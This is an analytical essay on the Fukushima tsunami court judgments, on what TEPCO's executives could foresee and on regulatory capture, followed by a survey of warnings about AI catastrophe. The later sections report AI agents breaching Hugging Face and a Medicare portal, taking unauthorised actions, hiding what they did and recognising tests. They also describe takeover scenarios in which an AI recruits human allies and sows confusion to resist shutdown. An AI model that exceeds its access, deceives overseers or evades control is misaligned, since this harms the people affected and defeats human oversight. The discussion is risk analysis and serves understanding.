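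The tenfold rise between the two analyses of the same plant is a good reason not to rely heavily on either. The JSCE had described the method behind the second analysis as an interim summary. The High Court thought the 2004 analysis fell well short of American practice. It also found no firm evidence that anyone at TEPCO had received the results of the second analysis before the disaster.

Even so, the High Court compared the 2004 figure with reactor safety goals. In April 2006, a panel of the Nuclear Safety Commission had proposed that damage to a reactor's core should occur no more than about once in 10,000 years, and that the containment, which keeps radioactive material inside, should fail no more than about once in 100,000 years. The court concluded that the risk from a tsunami above 10 metres was broadly within what regulators in Japan and abroad considered tolerable.

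The civil judges of 2025 considered that such figures could not simply be compared with the safety goals. An analyst first estimates how often a tsunami of a given height will come, then how likely it is to damage the plant's buildings and equipment, and then whether that damage will lead to an accident. The safety goals apply to the result of all three steps, but TEPCO's figures came only from the first. Since not every tsunami would cause an accident, the final figure would be lower.

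The High Court's comparison has another weakness, although this correction might seem to help TEPCO. The safety goals covered accidents from every cause, so a tsunami risk just under the limit would use up almost the whole allowance. The High Court accepted that at Fukushima Daiichi a tsunami above the 10-metre ground might lead directly to core damage and containment failure. In that case, the 2004 figure, which gave the committee's view half weight, was barely within the containment goal, and giving that view full weight could have pushed the figure to nearly twice the limit. The 2011 figure was almost ten times the limit even without full weight. The comparison was therefore reassuring only to someone who accepted the 2004 model and its weighting.

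### The 15.7-metre calculation and two alternatives

The High Court objected to the use of the civil engineers' method on a doubtful source. It also found that the assessment did not clearly call for using the 1896 fault. The committee had written that "similar" earthquakes could occur anywhere, and the court read "similar" as covering a range that included the earthquakes of 1611 and 1677.

The court was right that 15.7 metres was not a forecast. Nobody had shown that the sea was likely to reach that height, and a TEPCO engineer told Muto in June 2008 that there was no seismological basis for using the 1896 fault off Fukushima. The calculation can still show what would happen if such an earthquake occurred there. Doubts about whether it would occur belong in the estimate of its probability, as in the hazard analyses, and do not reduce the calculated wave height.

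TEPCO also had calculations for two other earthquakes, those of 1677 (Enpo) and 869 (Jogan).

| Model for the earthquake | Date of result | Highest water | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1896, moved to the sea off Fukushima | March 2008 | 15.707 m | No known earthquake of this type there |
| 1677, lengthened and moved north | August 2008 | 13.552 m | The same, and how to treat uneven slip |
| 869, from sand deposits | November 2008 | About 9 m | Unfinished model of the source |

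The 1677 calculation addressed the difference between north and south by using a southern earthquake for the southern part of the trench. The firm lengthened the fault in the civil engineers' model by 80 km to match a newer model from Ibaraki prefecture, based on a 2007 survey of the heights the waves had reached from Chiba to Fukushima.

The High Court thought this calculation had the same basic problem as the first, because it placed an earthquake where none was known. It also objected that some parts of the fault slipped more than others in Ibaraki's model, whereas the civil engineers' method assumed even slip. The firm had replaced the model with a simpler equivalent, and at a meeting on 2 March 2011 the civil engineers had still not decided how to handle uneven slip. This casts doubt on the exact height, but the result was more than 3 metres above the reactor ground, so the site would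 have been safe only if the error was large.

The calculation for the 869 tsunami did not depend on the long-term assessment. Researchers had used sand that the tsunami left far inland to work out where the earthquake started. TEPCO received a draft of their paper in October 2008 and calculated a wave of about 9 metres, just below the ground level at the reactors. A model published in 2010 gave a lower wave.

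The 9-metre figure did not include the usual search for the worst case. According to the civil judges, such a search would probably have raised it by 20% to 30%, to between about 10.8 and 11.7 metres. They found no evidence that the executives knew this or could have known it. The model was also unfinished, since researchers had studied the plains around Ishinomaki and Sendai well, but the coast south of Ukedo, a few kilometres north of the plant, still needed more study.

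The 1677 and 869 earthquakes gave TEPCO reasons to worry that did not depend on assuming an earthquake like the one in 1896 could occur farther south. Each calculation had flaws, and the High Court was entitled to find that none was mature. But the court mostly examined them one at a time. An engineer who saw that calculations for three different sources put the water near or above ground level at the reactors could reasonably have been more worried than any one calculation justified.

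### The 2011 earthquake and the 2019 revision

In the earthquake of 11 March 2011, the two sides of the fault moved more than 50 metres past each other in places. The High Court reported the general view that a tsunami earthquake near the trench and an 869-type earthquake had occurred together. In the second edition of its assessment, in November 2011, the Earthquake Headquarters recorded very large movement in part of the zone along the trench and included the sea off Fukushima in the area that had ruptured.

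Part of the committee's zone had therefore helped produce an enormous tsunami. But the committee had forecast a separate earthquake of about magnitude 8.2, and the 2011 earthquake does not show whether that kind can occur off Fukushima. The science ministry, which runs the Earthquake Headquarters' secretariat, acknowledged that its forecasting method had been unable to predict the 2011 earthquake.

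The disaster counts more clearly against some of the reasons for doubting the committee. A coast that had been quiet for 400 years was storing enormous strain, so the lack of recorded earthquakes was a poor guide to safety. The idea that plate boundaries break every 100 to 150 years also proved wrong there.

The Earthquake Headquarters kept the whole trench as a single zone in its February 2019 revision. According to the appointed attorneys, the seismologists had considered the shape of the plate boundary, the forces on it, earlier giant earthquakes and current seismic activity. The seismologists did not mention the sediment wedge, and the attorneys took this as a sign that the wedge had never been important.

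The High Court emphasised the questions that the revision still left open. The revision described the mechanism of tsunami earthquakes as poorly understood, and called for surveys of the seabed near the trench and better ways of calculating probabilities with limited data.

The seismologists who kept the zone undivided in 2019 knew what had happened in 2011, so their decision does not independently confirm the 2002 view. But they also had much more data, and could have excluded Fukushima if the differences between north and south had been a strong reason to do so. The revision makes it harder to dismiss the original forecast as bad science, though it does not supply the explanation missing from the document TEPCO had in 2008.

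## How regulators, other utilities and TEPCO treated the assessment

Seismologists could not agree on how reliable the long-term assessment was, but judges could also consider how others had responded to it. Most public bodies left it out of their plans, and no power company stopped a reactor because of it. The criminal courts counted this against the assessment. The appointed attorneys replied that officials and companies sometimes ignore good warnings.

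Suppose a harbour office announces that a sandbank may have shifted into the ferry channel, and every ferry keeps to its usual route. The captains may think the office is wrong, or they may think it could be right but that a careful captain would carry on until someone has measured the depth. A captain new to the harbour may know only that everyone else is still sailing. The captains' behaviour could therefore be evidence of what informed people believed, what a reasonable operator would do, or what one captain knew, and it may be good evidence of one and poor evidence of another.

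### The disaster planners

The Central Disaster Management Council, which is chaired by the prime minister and includes the whole cabinet, draws up Japan's national disaster plans. In January 2006 one of its expert panels published a list of the earthquakes off north-eastern Japan that the government should prepare for. According to the Tokyo High Court, the panel considered only areas with a known earthquake of about magnitude 7 or more. It then removed earthquakes with no confirmed repeat, reasoning that they must occur at long intervals and so were unlikely to happen again soon.

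This rule excluded the sea off Fukushima and Ibaraki. It also excluded the 1677 earthquake off Boso, which the panel set aside until researchers had studied tsunami deposits further. The panel kept the 1896 earthquake on the list because it thought the 1611 earthquake had ruptured an area that included the same source. Some panel members objected to leaving Fukushima out.

Because of the panel's rule, its decision is weak evidence of what experts believed about Fukushima. Nobody can confirm a repeat where no first earthquake is on record, so the panel could exclude the area without deciding whether the Earthquake Headquarters was right about the trench. The panel's reason is also better suited to a national plan than to a nuclear plant, which the September 2006 guidelines required to withstand even extremely rare tsunamis.

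Fukushima Prefecture did not use the assessment in the flood maps it drew up in about 2007. Ibaraki Prefecture's maps, published in October 2007, covered the 1677 earthquake and one like the 1896 earthquake, but not an earthquake off Fukushima.

The transport ministry used the assessment. After the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, it convened a committee on Japan's coastal defences and gave the members a map that, like the assessment, showed the whole trench as one zone. It also followed the assessment in deciding where to place offshore wave gauges. TEPCO's shareholders cited the ministry's use of it as a sign that the assessment was credible. In the 2025 civil judgment published by the Courts of Japan, the judges answered that the ministry had simply copied the forecast, leaving out its confidence rating, and had not checked its reliability.

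That is a fair answer, but the judges applied it unevenly. They counted the council's omission against foreseeability, at least to some degree, regardless of its reasons. If a ministry's decision to adopt a forecast without examining it does not make the forecast more credible, a panel's decision to exclude it without examining it should not make it less credible.

### What NISA did

On 5 August 2002, five days after the assessment came out, NISA asked TEPCO to calculate how high a tsunami of the kind the assessment described would rise at Fukushima Daiichi. According to the civil judgment, a TEPCO engineer resisted for about 40 minutes. NISA and TEPCO then agreed that TEPCO would instead ask a member of the Earthquake Headquarters' committees how they had reached their conclusion.

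The engineer passed on the member's answer to NISA and said that TEPCO would treat the assessment as one possibility in the civil engineers' planned study of tsunami probabilities. TEPCO also said that the plant was safe according to the civil engineers' method, and that the plate boundary off Fukushima differed from the boundary off Sanriku. NISA did not object, and the judges found no later occasion on which it told TEPCO to act on the assessment.

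NISA did worry about tsunamis in general. In 2006 it ran a study group on flooding at nuclear plants and asked their operators what would happen if a tsunami exceeded the design height. In October it told them to consider how they would cope if such a wave disabled the emergency seawater pumps. TEPCO replied in April 2007 that it was looking into watertight pump motors. Three months later an earthquake shut down Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, TEPCO's nuclear plant on the opposite coast, and the company moved its staff to work on earthquake resistance. NISA then decided to deal with tsunami defences in the seismic safety review.

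In May 2009 NISA adopted an internal rule for sorting new scientific findings into three classes. A company had to reflect findings in the top class in its safety assessment. Findings in the middle class might lead to a fresh assessment, and those in the lowest class were "reference information". NISA put the March 2009 revision of the long-term assessment in the lowest class.

The appointed attorneys pointed out that a national earthquake hazard map published that July incorporated the assessment, and that NISA had put the map in the middle class. The High Court replied that the map combined forecasts of very different reliability and gave no new grounds for the trench forecast. The NISA official who examined the safety reviews also did not think they should include the assessment.

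### The circularity objection

The attorneys argued that none of this showed that the assessment lacked credibility. They said NISA had uncritically followed TEPCO, which knew more than anyone else about the safety of its own plant. If NISA was silent because it trusted TEPCO, TEPCO's executives could not cite that silence as independent support for their judgment. The attorneys added that Tohoku Electric, which also left the assessment out, had merely made the same mistake as TEPCO.

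The High Court answered this argument in one sentence, saying that the attorneys were reasoning backwards from the outcome of the case. It meant that they had started from the belief that the assessment deserved action and concluded that everyone who failed to act was at fault.

This is a good reply to the point about Tohoku Electric, because the attorneys could call that company's decision a mistake only if they had already shown that the assessment was sound, which was the question in dispute. The reply works much less well for NISA. NISA asked for a calculation in 2002 and gave way when TEPCO resisted, which is clear without knowing about the 2011 tsunami or believing the assessment. NISA also did not have the 15.7-metre figure for almost all of this time, so its silence cannot show that it had considered the figure and found it harmless.

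The regulator's reliance on companies was also risky because, according to *Reflections on the TEPCO Trial*, TEPCO had made false reports during government inspections of its nuclear plants more than 200 times in the years before the disaster.

Still, officials did check some of what the companies told them. In 2010, the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization, a public body that checked the companies' work with its own analysis, reviewed Tohoku Electric's tsunami report for the Onagawa plant. It used a model of the 869 earthquake because it regarded the model as the latest science, but it left out the long-term assessment and found the report acceptable. This suggests that at least one official body could use new research and still leave out the assessment.

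### The parliamentary inquiry

The strongest support for the circularity objection comes from outside the trials. In 2012 a commission set up by parliament reported on the causes of the disaster after 900 hours of hearings. Its ten members included a seismologist, two lawyers and a local resident. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*, the commission found that the relationship between NISA and TEPCO amounted to "regulatory capture", in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control.

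The commission, known as NAIIC, also rejected TEPCO's claim that nobody could have foreseen the disaster. Common Dreams' *Fukushima Nuclear Disaster 'Clearly Man-Made', says Parliamentary Panel* (2012) quotes the commission's conclusion that the regulators and TEPCO's management had "deliberately postponed" decisions despite several opportunities to act. The commission's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, wrote in its report that the accident "could and should have been foreseen and prevented".

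If the commission was right, NISA's inaction is very poor evidence that its officials had considered the assessment and judged it inadequate, because a captured regulator might stay silent about a good warning as readily as about a bad one. The High Court treated NISA's conduct as an important indication of how much safety the law expected. Its reasoning would have been more convincing if it had explained why the commission's findings did not undermine that use of NISA's conduct.

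The findings are weaker evidence that the executives were guilty. The commission was judging how institutions had behaved over many years, and it did not have to prove beyond reasonable doubt what three men could have foreseen. Kurokawa's "foreseen" is also a looser term than the courts' "foreseeability". *Examining Regulatory Capture*, by Kurokawa and Ninomiya, describes the tsunami as a once-in-a-millennium event for the region. Even if Japan should have prepared for such an event, it does not follow that a particular executive was obliged to stop the reactors.

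Regulatory capture also does not explain every omission, since it has no obvious bearing on the Central Disaster Management Council or the two prefectures, which did not regulate TEPCO. However, the council is part of the Cabinet Office, whose officials had objected to the assessment before its publication, so its decision was not a wholly independent judgment.

### The other power companies

The behaviour of other operators bears more directly on what a reasonable operator would have done. Tohoku Electric assessed its Onagawa plant, north of Fukushima, with the 1896 fault off Sanriku, where the civil engineers' method placed it, and kept the plant running. The company had less reason to worry than TEPCO because Onagawa stood on higher ground.

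Japan Atomic Power ran Tokai No. 2, a nuclear plant on the Ibaraki coast. On 5 August 2008 its executive committee approved a study of defences against the tsunami implied by the assessment. The company calculated that an earthquake like that of 1896 would raise the sea to 12.24 metres above the local harbour datum and flood the site. It was already planning to build an embankment a little over 10 metres high from mud left over from other works. The embankment would keep out a tsunami like that of 1677, but not the higher one.

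Japan Atomic Power therefore began adding flood doors, shutters and low barriers to the buildings in December 2008. It finished the embankment in May 2009 and the rest in September. The criminal trial judges described these works as defences based on separate sources for the north and south of the trench. The civil judges found that the works also accounted for part of the danger from an 1896-type earthquake.

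The civil judges gave this limited weight for two reasons. The company had not calculated the water pressure that the doors and shutters needed to withstand, and they were inadequate as watertight protection. It had also acted partly to avoid redoing the work later, and not because it believed a serious accident was otherwise likely, and it never shut the plant.

These are good reasons to doubt that Tokai No. 2 supports the case for a shutdown. But the works there show that a power company could regard the assessment as unproven and still spend money in response to it. That supports a duty to take modest precautions, which was not the attorneys' main argument.

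Tokai No. 2 also shows that official reports are a poor guide to what companies thought. Japan Atomic Power decided to leave the assessment out of its report for the seismic safety review and rely on the 1677 earthquake instead. Meanwhile, its builders were installing flood doors because of the assessment.

The companies did not reach their positions independently, either. After Muto decided how TEPCO would handle the assessment, his staff explained the plan to the other operators. Tohoku Electric agreed. At an internal meeting at Japan Atomic Power, someone asked whether it was all right to put the matter off, but the company eventually followed TEPCO. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than the same number of separate decisions would be.

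### The briefings in 2008

CNIC's *Former TEPCO Management Not Responsible for Fukushima Nuclear Disaster* criticises the acquittals and accuses the executives of delaying and rejecting measures that TEPCO's executive committee had already approved. The head of TEPCO's earthquake response centre similarly told prosecutors that a meeting on 16 February 2008, which all three executives attended, had accepted his proposal. His slides proposed raising the assumed tsunami height to at least 7.7 metres because of a possible earthquake along the trench.

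The criminal and civil judges of the Tokyo High Court both rejected his account. The minutes recorded no discussion of tsunamis, the 2008 calculation was not yet finished, and in May a TEPCO engineer told other companies that the policy was still undecided. The civil judges accepted that he had presented the slides but found that nobody had made a decision. They also noted that prosecutors had questioned him as a suspect, so he may have had a motive to share the responsibility.

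At the more important meeting, on 10 June 2008, the civil engineering group told Muto about the 15.7-metre figure. The meeting lasted at least an hour and a half, and the figure astonished those present. The engineers said that a wall alone would have to rise about 10 metres above the 10-metre-high ground, although an offshore breakwater might reduce this to about 3 metres. They also told Muto in their paper that Japan Atomic Power was considering defences based on the assessment and that Tohoku Electric saw no need to adopt it as a design assumption.

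The head of the engineers' group told Muto that the assessment offered no clear grounds for its forecast, but that the earthquake could not be ruled out scientifically. He recommended including it anyway, because experts who would examine the seismic safety review wanted it included and TEPCO would not pass without it.

Both courts concluded from this that the staff were worried about passing the review, not about an approaching tsunami. The evidence supports that reading, but the staff's motive does not determine what Muto should have done. If the regulator's advisers thought that a safe plant had to allow for this earthquake, their opinion was a reason to take it seriously. The disagreement between the officials and some of their outside experts also complicates the claim that the regulator's side had dismissed the assessment.

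Muto asked how the two maps of the sea differed, how reliable the calculation was, and how the engineers had estimated the probabilities. He then told them to explain the probabilities in more detail, look for ways to lower the water on the 4-metre ground, find out which permits a breakwater would need, and study protection for the equipment. Muto later testified that the discussion at the meeting never reached defences. The civil judges did not believe him, partly because a memo written straight after the meeting recorded his instructions about defences.

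On 31 July the engineers reported that a breakwater would cost tens of billions of yen, take at least four years, and lower the water on the 4-metre ground by only one or two metres. Muto decided that TEPCO should not judge the assessment alone. The company would ask the civil engineers' society to study it and would build whatever defences the results required. In the meantime it would use the existing method in the seismic safety review, if outside experts agreed.

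TEPCO's staff considered more than scientific doubt in the paper they prepared for the other companies. They described the assessment as impossible to refute, partly because one of the experts on the safety review had given it full weight in the 2004 survey. They also warned that adopting it would immediately put the required height far above the existing one, and that TEPCO could not build the defences quickly. They proposed to carry out whatever measures were possible before the study ended, in about three years. When the tsunami came, TEPCO had no defences designed for water above the 10-metre ground.

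The best evidence that Muto's plan was reasonable is that the outside experts accepted it. One professor had earlier said that TEPCO should treat the earthquake as a possible source, but in October 2008 he said that including it in the safety review would be rather excessive. However, the experts had approved a way of handling the review, which is different from advising that the reactors could safely run for three years without new defences. The value of their consent also depends on how much TEPCO told them, because in June the staff had noted that showing experts the current results carried a risk.

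### What each executive knew

After July 2008 the executives received only scattered pieces of information:

| Date | Executive | What he learned |
|---|---|---|
| Early August 2008 | Takekuro | The calculated water level was high, the assessment was unclear, and the civil engineers would study it |
| 11 February 2009 | All three | Some people thought a tsunami of about 14 metres might come |
| April or May 2009 | Takekuro | The figure was 15.7 metres, and there were several reasons to doubt it |
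| May or June 2009 | Muto | The civil engineers would also study the 869 earthquake |
| June 2009 | Takekuro | The study would take about three years |

The head of the department that managed the nuclear equipment made the remark about 14 metres at a meeting about earthquake safety, and nobody asked him what he meant. An employee taking notes wrote "problem" and "can't release" beside the entry on tsunamis. The civil judges took this to mean that the company had not yet settled on a tsunami height and should not publish one.

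The courts found no proof that Katsumata knew more than this. Nobody had told him where the figure came from, and the attorneys argued that he should have asked. Their argument is understandable, because asking would have been easy. But the prosecution had to prove something close to knowledge that the reactors must stop, and failing to follow up a passing remark falls far short of that.

Takekuro followed it up and learned of the 15.7-metre figure. The department head told him that the assessment gave no concrete grounds, that its publisher had little confidence in the location, that the Central Disaster Management Council had not adopted it, and that leading scholars accepted TEPCO's plan. Takekuro asked for the necessary defences once the outlook was clearer.

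The council's omission matters more for judging Takekuro's response than as evidence about the sea floor. Even if the panel left Fukushima out for reasons unrelated to seismology, Takekuro heard only that a body chaired by the prime minister had not adopted the forecast. Someone told this by a senior colleague may reasonably worry less. The civil judges also found that none of the engineers, the scholars they consulted or the NISA officials had felt that a tsunami above the 10-metre ground was imminent. Some of these people had reason to play down their earlier fears, but no record from before the disaster showed any of them telling the executives to stop the reactors.

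For the same reason, the circularity objection is weaker when applied to what the executives knew than to what NISA believed. An executive who did not know that his company had talked NISA out of a calculation in 2002 could honestly find NISA's silence reassuring. Muto had less excuse for this after July 2008, because he had decided that the safety review would go ahead without the assessment, and TEPCO had not shown NISA the 15.7-metre figure, so NISA could not object to it.

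## Who warns of AI catastrophe and who disputes the warnings

TEPCO's executives had to judge one main document, which came from a government body and included a map and a probability. People who run AI companies receive many warnings of AI catastrophe, which here means mass death or injury caused by an AI system's own actions or by people using it. Some warnings come from individual scientists, others from groups of signatories or international panels. The individual scientists tend to give dates and probabilities, while the panels, which have more authority, say that nobody can estimate the probability reliably.

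### Individual scientists

One of the most specific warnings came from Paul Christiano, who spoke in November 2026 at a Toronto lecture series hosted by Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks. Christiano once led OpenAI's research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his opening claim that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant that AI systems with their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and that even the US president could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die.

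Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at "something like a coin flip" over three years if AI development continues as fast as possible. His figure for the next year alone was about 10%, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). If both figures assume the same pace of development, they imply that the risk rises steeply, to about 44% over the following two years if no takeover occurs in the first.

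He also said that an AI system could take over by recruiting human allies and playing people with conflicting goals against each other (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). If a government then tried to shut the system down, ordinary people might not know whether the AI, the government or a technology company was causing the trouble.

*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Hinton gave a more general warning at the same event: superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is closer than expected, and nobody knows how to keep it under control. Two months earlier, the head of alignment science at the AI company Anthropic had written in a post that AI could kill all humans and that he put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes the post but then restates its deadline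 as 2030, about six years too early, so anyone relying on such a figure needs the original wording.

None of these figures comes with a calculation that others can check. The earthquake committee's 20% was uncertain too, but readers could at least argue about which earthquakes to count. Christiano's estimate of even odds is worth hearing because he has followed the field closely for years, but it is a personal judgment, so an expert who disagrees has no data to re-examine.

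### Collective statements

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, organised a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

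Statements like these show that concern is widespread, including among the people who build the systems. But a sentence that hundreds of people will sign has to leave out whatever they disagree about. A signatory to the 2023 statement could have put the chance of extinction at 1% or at 50%, and could have been worried about a rogue system or about a terrorist using a chatbot.

### Official assessments

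Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain commissioned a regular scientific review of AI risks. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), drew on more than 100 experts, including advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. Japan and China are listed among the nominating countries, but the United States, home of several leading AI companies, is not.

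In their chapter on loss of control, Bengio and colleagues consider scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. They give no probability, writing that "Expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control varies greatly". Some experts find it implausible, while others think it "sufficiently likely" to deserve attention because it could be so severe. Bengio and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different expectations about what AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. They conclude there is "insufficient evidence to reliably determine" whether today's capabilities and tendencies would grow into such a risk.

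They were more definite about the present danger: "Current AI systems do not pose immediate loss of control risks". But they used only evidence published before December 2025. They reported that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, could reliably complete some programming jobs that take a person half an hour. The length of task an agent could manage had doubled about every seven months since 2019, they found. At that pace it would more than triple in a year, so the reassurance was out of date by late 2026.

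The review reports that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice develop biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues found it hard to tell how much practical obstacles, such as the difficulty of obtaining materials, would still hinder such a person.

The UN General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members. The central warning of the panel's *Preliminary Report*, published in July 2026, is that safeguards cannot keep up with AI's growing capabilities. Rudaw quotes a more specific sentence: "There are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions." The panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio similarly says in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) that science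 cannot guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, whether on its own or through malicious users.

The panel gave more detail in September, in a brief on a breach by OpenAI's agents that summer. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the members did not predict a severe loss of control, but they refused to treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) quotes the brief's sentence on extinction and similar outcomes: "[n]o reliable estimate of these outcomes' likelihood is available".

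Both bodies have less official standing than their titles suggest, because neither speaks for a government as the Earthquake Headquarters does. The UN panel's members serve in a personal capacity, and the UN neither reviews nor approves their findings. The safety report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. The bodies are not fully independent of each other, because Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other. However, the safety report's contributors come from both sides of the dispute, and include Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, two of the best-known sceptics about AI catastrophe.

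IFLScience's *Global Experts Identify 17 “Catastrophic” Threats To Human Health This Century* (2026) reports that a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* found two threats that could cause extinction by 2100. According to Williams (2026), in *Humanity could become extinct by 2100*, these are nuclear war and the use of AI to develop biological weapons, and the commission considered both improbable.

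| Who gave the warning | Standing | Likelihood | Period | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Individual researcher | About 10% | One year | AI takeover |
| Christiano | Individual researcher | About 50% at full speed | Three years | AI takeover |
| Anthropic's head of alignment science | Individual at an AI company | Over 10% | Ten years | Death of all humans |
| Signatories of the 2023 statement | Scientists and company heads | None given | None given | Extinction |
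| Bengio and colleagues | Experts advised by government nominees | None given | None given | Loss of control, weapons and others |
| UN panel | Experts appointed by the General Assembly | No reliable estimate | None given | Loss of control |
| *Lancet* commission | Experts convened by a journal | Low | To 2100 | AI-assisted biological weapons |

### Surveys and forecasting studies

Surveys may give a probability of catastrophe that does not depend on one person's judgment. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the largest well-known example, which is now mainly of historical interest. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked one group how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5%, and the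 mean was about 16% because a minority gave very high figures.

A second group answered nearly the same question, but theirs specified humans' inability to control AI as the cause. Their median was 10%. The narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one, which includes it. The difference suggests that many respondents had no settled estimate and that the question's wording influenced their answers.

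The Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, used a more careful method in 2022. It brought together specialists and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, and had them spend months trying to persuade each other. Even after this, the median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38%.

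The institute got a more usable answer by asking a narrower question in *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely people were to cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic that kills more than 100,000. The median expert estimate was 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Over ten years, those rates amount to about 3% and 14%. With a set of safeguards in place, the 1.5% estimate fell to 0.4% a year.

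These are still opinions, and a median does not show how far the experts differed. But unlike a bare probability of extinction, the study gives details that a company can act on: the harm, the ability that would make it more likely and the precautions that would make it less likely.

### What the forecasters have got right

Most experts in that study expected AI to reach the virologists' level only after 2030. The institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it had already reached that level in the spring of 2025.

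Similar mistakes were common. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts about AI's capabilities and AI companies' revenue. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

Todd's scores do not support believing the people who worry most about catastrophe just because many of them also predicted fast progress. A forecast of catastrophe combines at least two judgments: how likely AI is to become capable enough, and how likely a capable system is to do mass harm. Suppose two forecasters both gave a 20% chance that AI would reach some dangerous level of ability by 2030. One thought the chance of catastrophe would then be 5%, and the other 60%, so their overall estimates were 1% and 12%. If AI reaches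 that level early, their estimates should rise to 5% and 60%. The second estimate would still be twelve times the first, and AI's having reached that level would not show which forecaster was right about the harm.

Someone in 1950 could have correctly predicted that air travel would soon be fast and cheap but been badly wrong about how many passengers would die in crashes, because safety depended on what engineers, airlines and governments did about the danger. The harm from AI is hard to forecast for the same reason.

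In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute scored the short-term predictions that participants had made in 2022. Specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, although both had underestimated AI. The institute found no clear relationship between participants' accuracy and how much long-term danger they foresaw.

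Waiting will not settle the matter quickly either. A year without catastrophe has a probability of 90% if the true annual risk is 10%, and 99% if it is 1%, so one such year is only slight evidence for the lower figure.

### What has already happened

Evidence about real systems has grown stronger since the safety report appeared. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The UN panel's members thought this incident combined the three conditions researchers had warned about: a goal the developers did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. Bengio stressed that it had happened in a real system, not a laboratory.

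The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gave two explanations. The immediate one was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. The more worrying one was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. Both can be true, but they call for different responses, because better security might fix the first problem, while an agent that understands the safeguards could plan around them.

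In June 2026 another OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". In August, Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that a British safety evaluation had found agents running on both companies' models taking unauthorised actions online.

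California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Linford (2026), in *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court*, writes that the suit concerns 80 incidents of lost control, including the one at Hugging Face. These are allegations that OpenAI can contest. A rate of disasters cannot be calculated from the number, because it depends on how closely people were watching and what they chose to count.

These incidents are far from mass harm, and none of the accounts describes a death or injury. People stopped the Hugging Face breach, whereas the safety report uses "loss of control" for cases that people cannot reverse, or can reverse only at extreme cost. To kill many people, an agent would also need to reach something that could kill them, such as a power grid or a laboratory, and keep going while people tried to stop it.

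The incidents are better evidence for the first part of the predicted sequence than for the rest. Sceptics can no longer say, as they could before 2026, that agents evade controls only in artificial experiments. But the claim that AI could go from breaching a portal to causing a mass disaster still rests on reasoning about more capable systems with more access.

### The sceptical case

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will change the world more as electricity did than as a new species would. Companies take years to reorganise their work around a new tool, and they move even more slowly in dangerous settings because regulators and customers demand proof that it works. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish a system's ability from its power, since even an extremely clever AI has only the access that people give it.

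They apply this to the story of an AI that is told to make paperclips and seizes the world's resources to do so. They argue that an AI that misunderstood instructions so badly would first fail at many smaller jobs, so nobody would put it in charge of anything important. For the remaining danger, they recommend ordinary protections that work whether or not the AI has good goals, such as limiting what it may access, monitoring it and building in automatic cut-offs.

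This is a strong argument against treating catastrophe as the expected result, and the Hugging Face breach partly supports it, since the UN panel thought that basic security had been missing. But the missing security also counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that companies will be careful before they give an unproven system dangerous access, because in 2026 one of the world's leading AI companies was testing agents without adequate precautions. The argument is also weaker for a system that understands its instructions and behaves well during tests. Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly recognise tests, and Christiano made the same point in Toronto.

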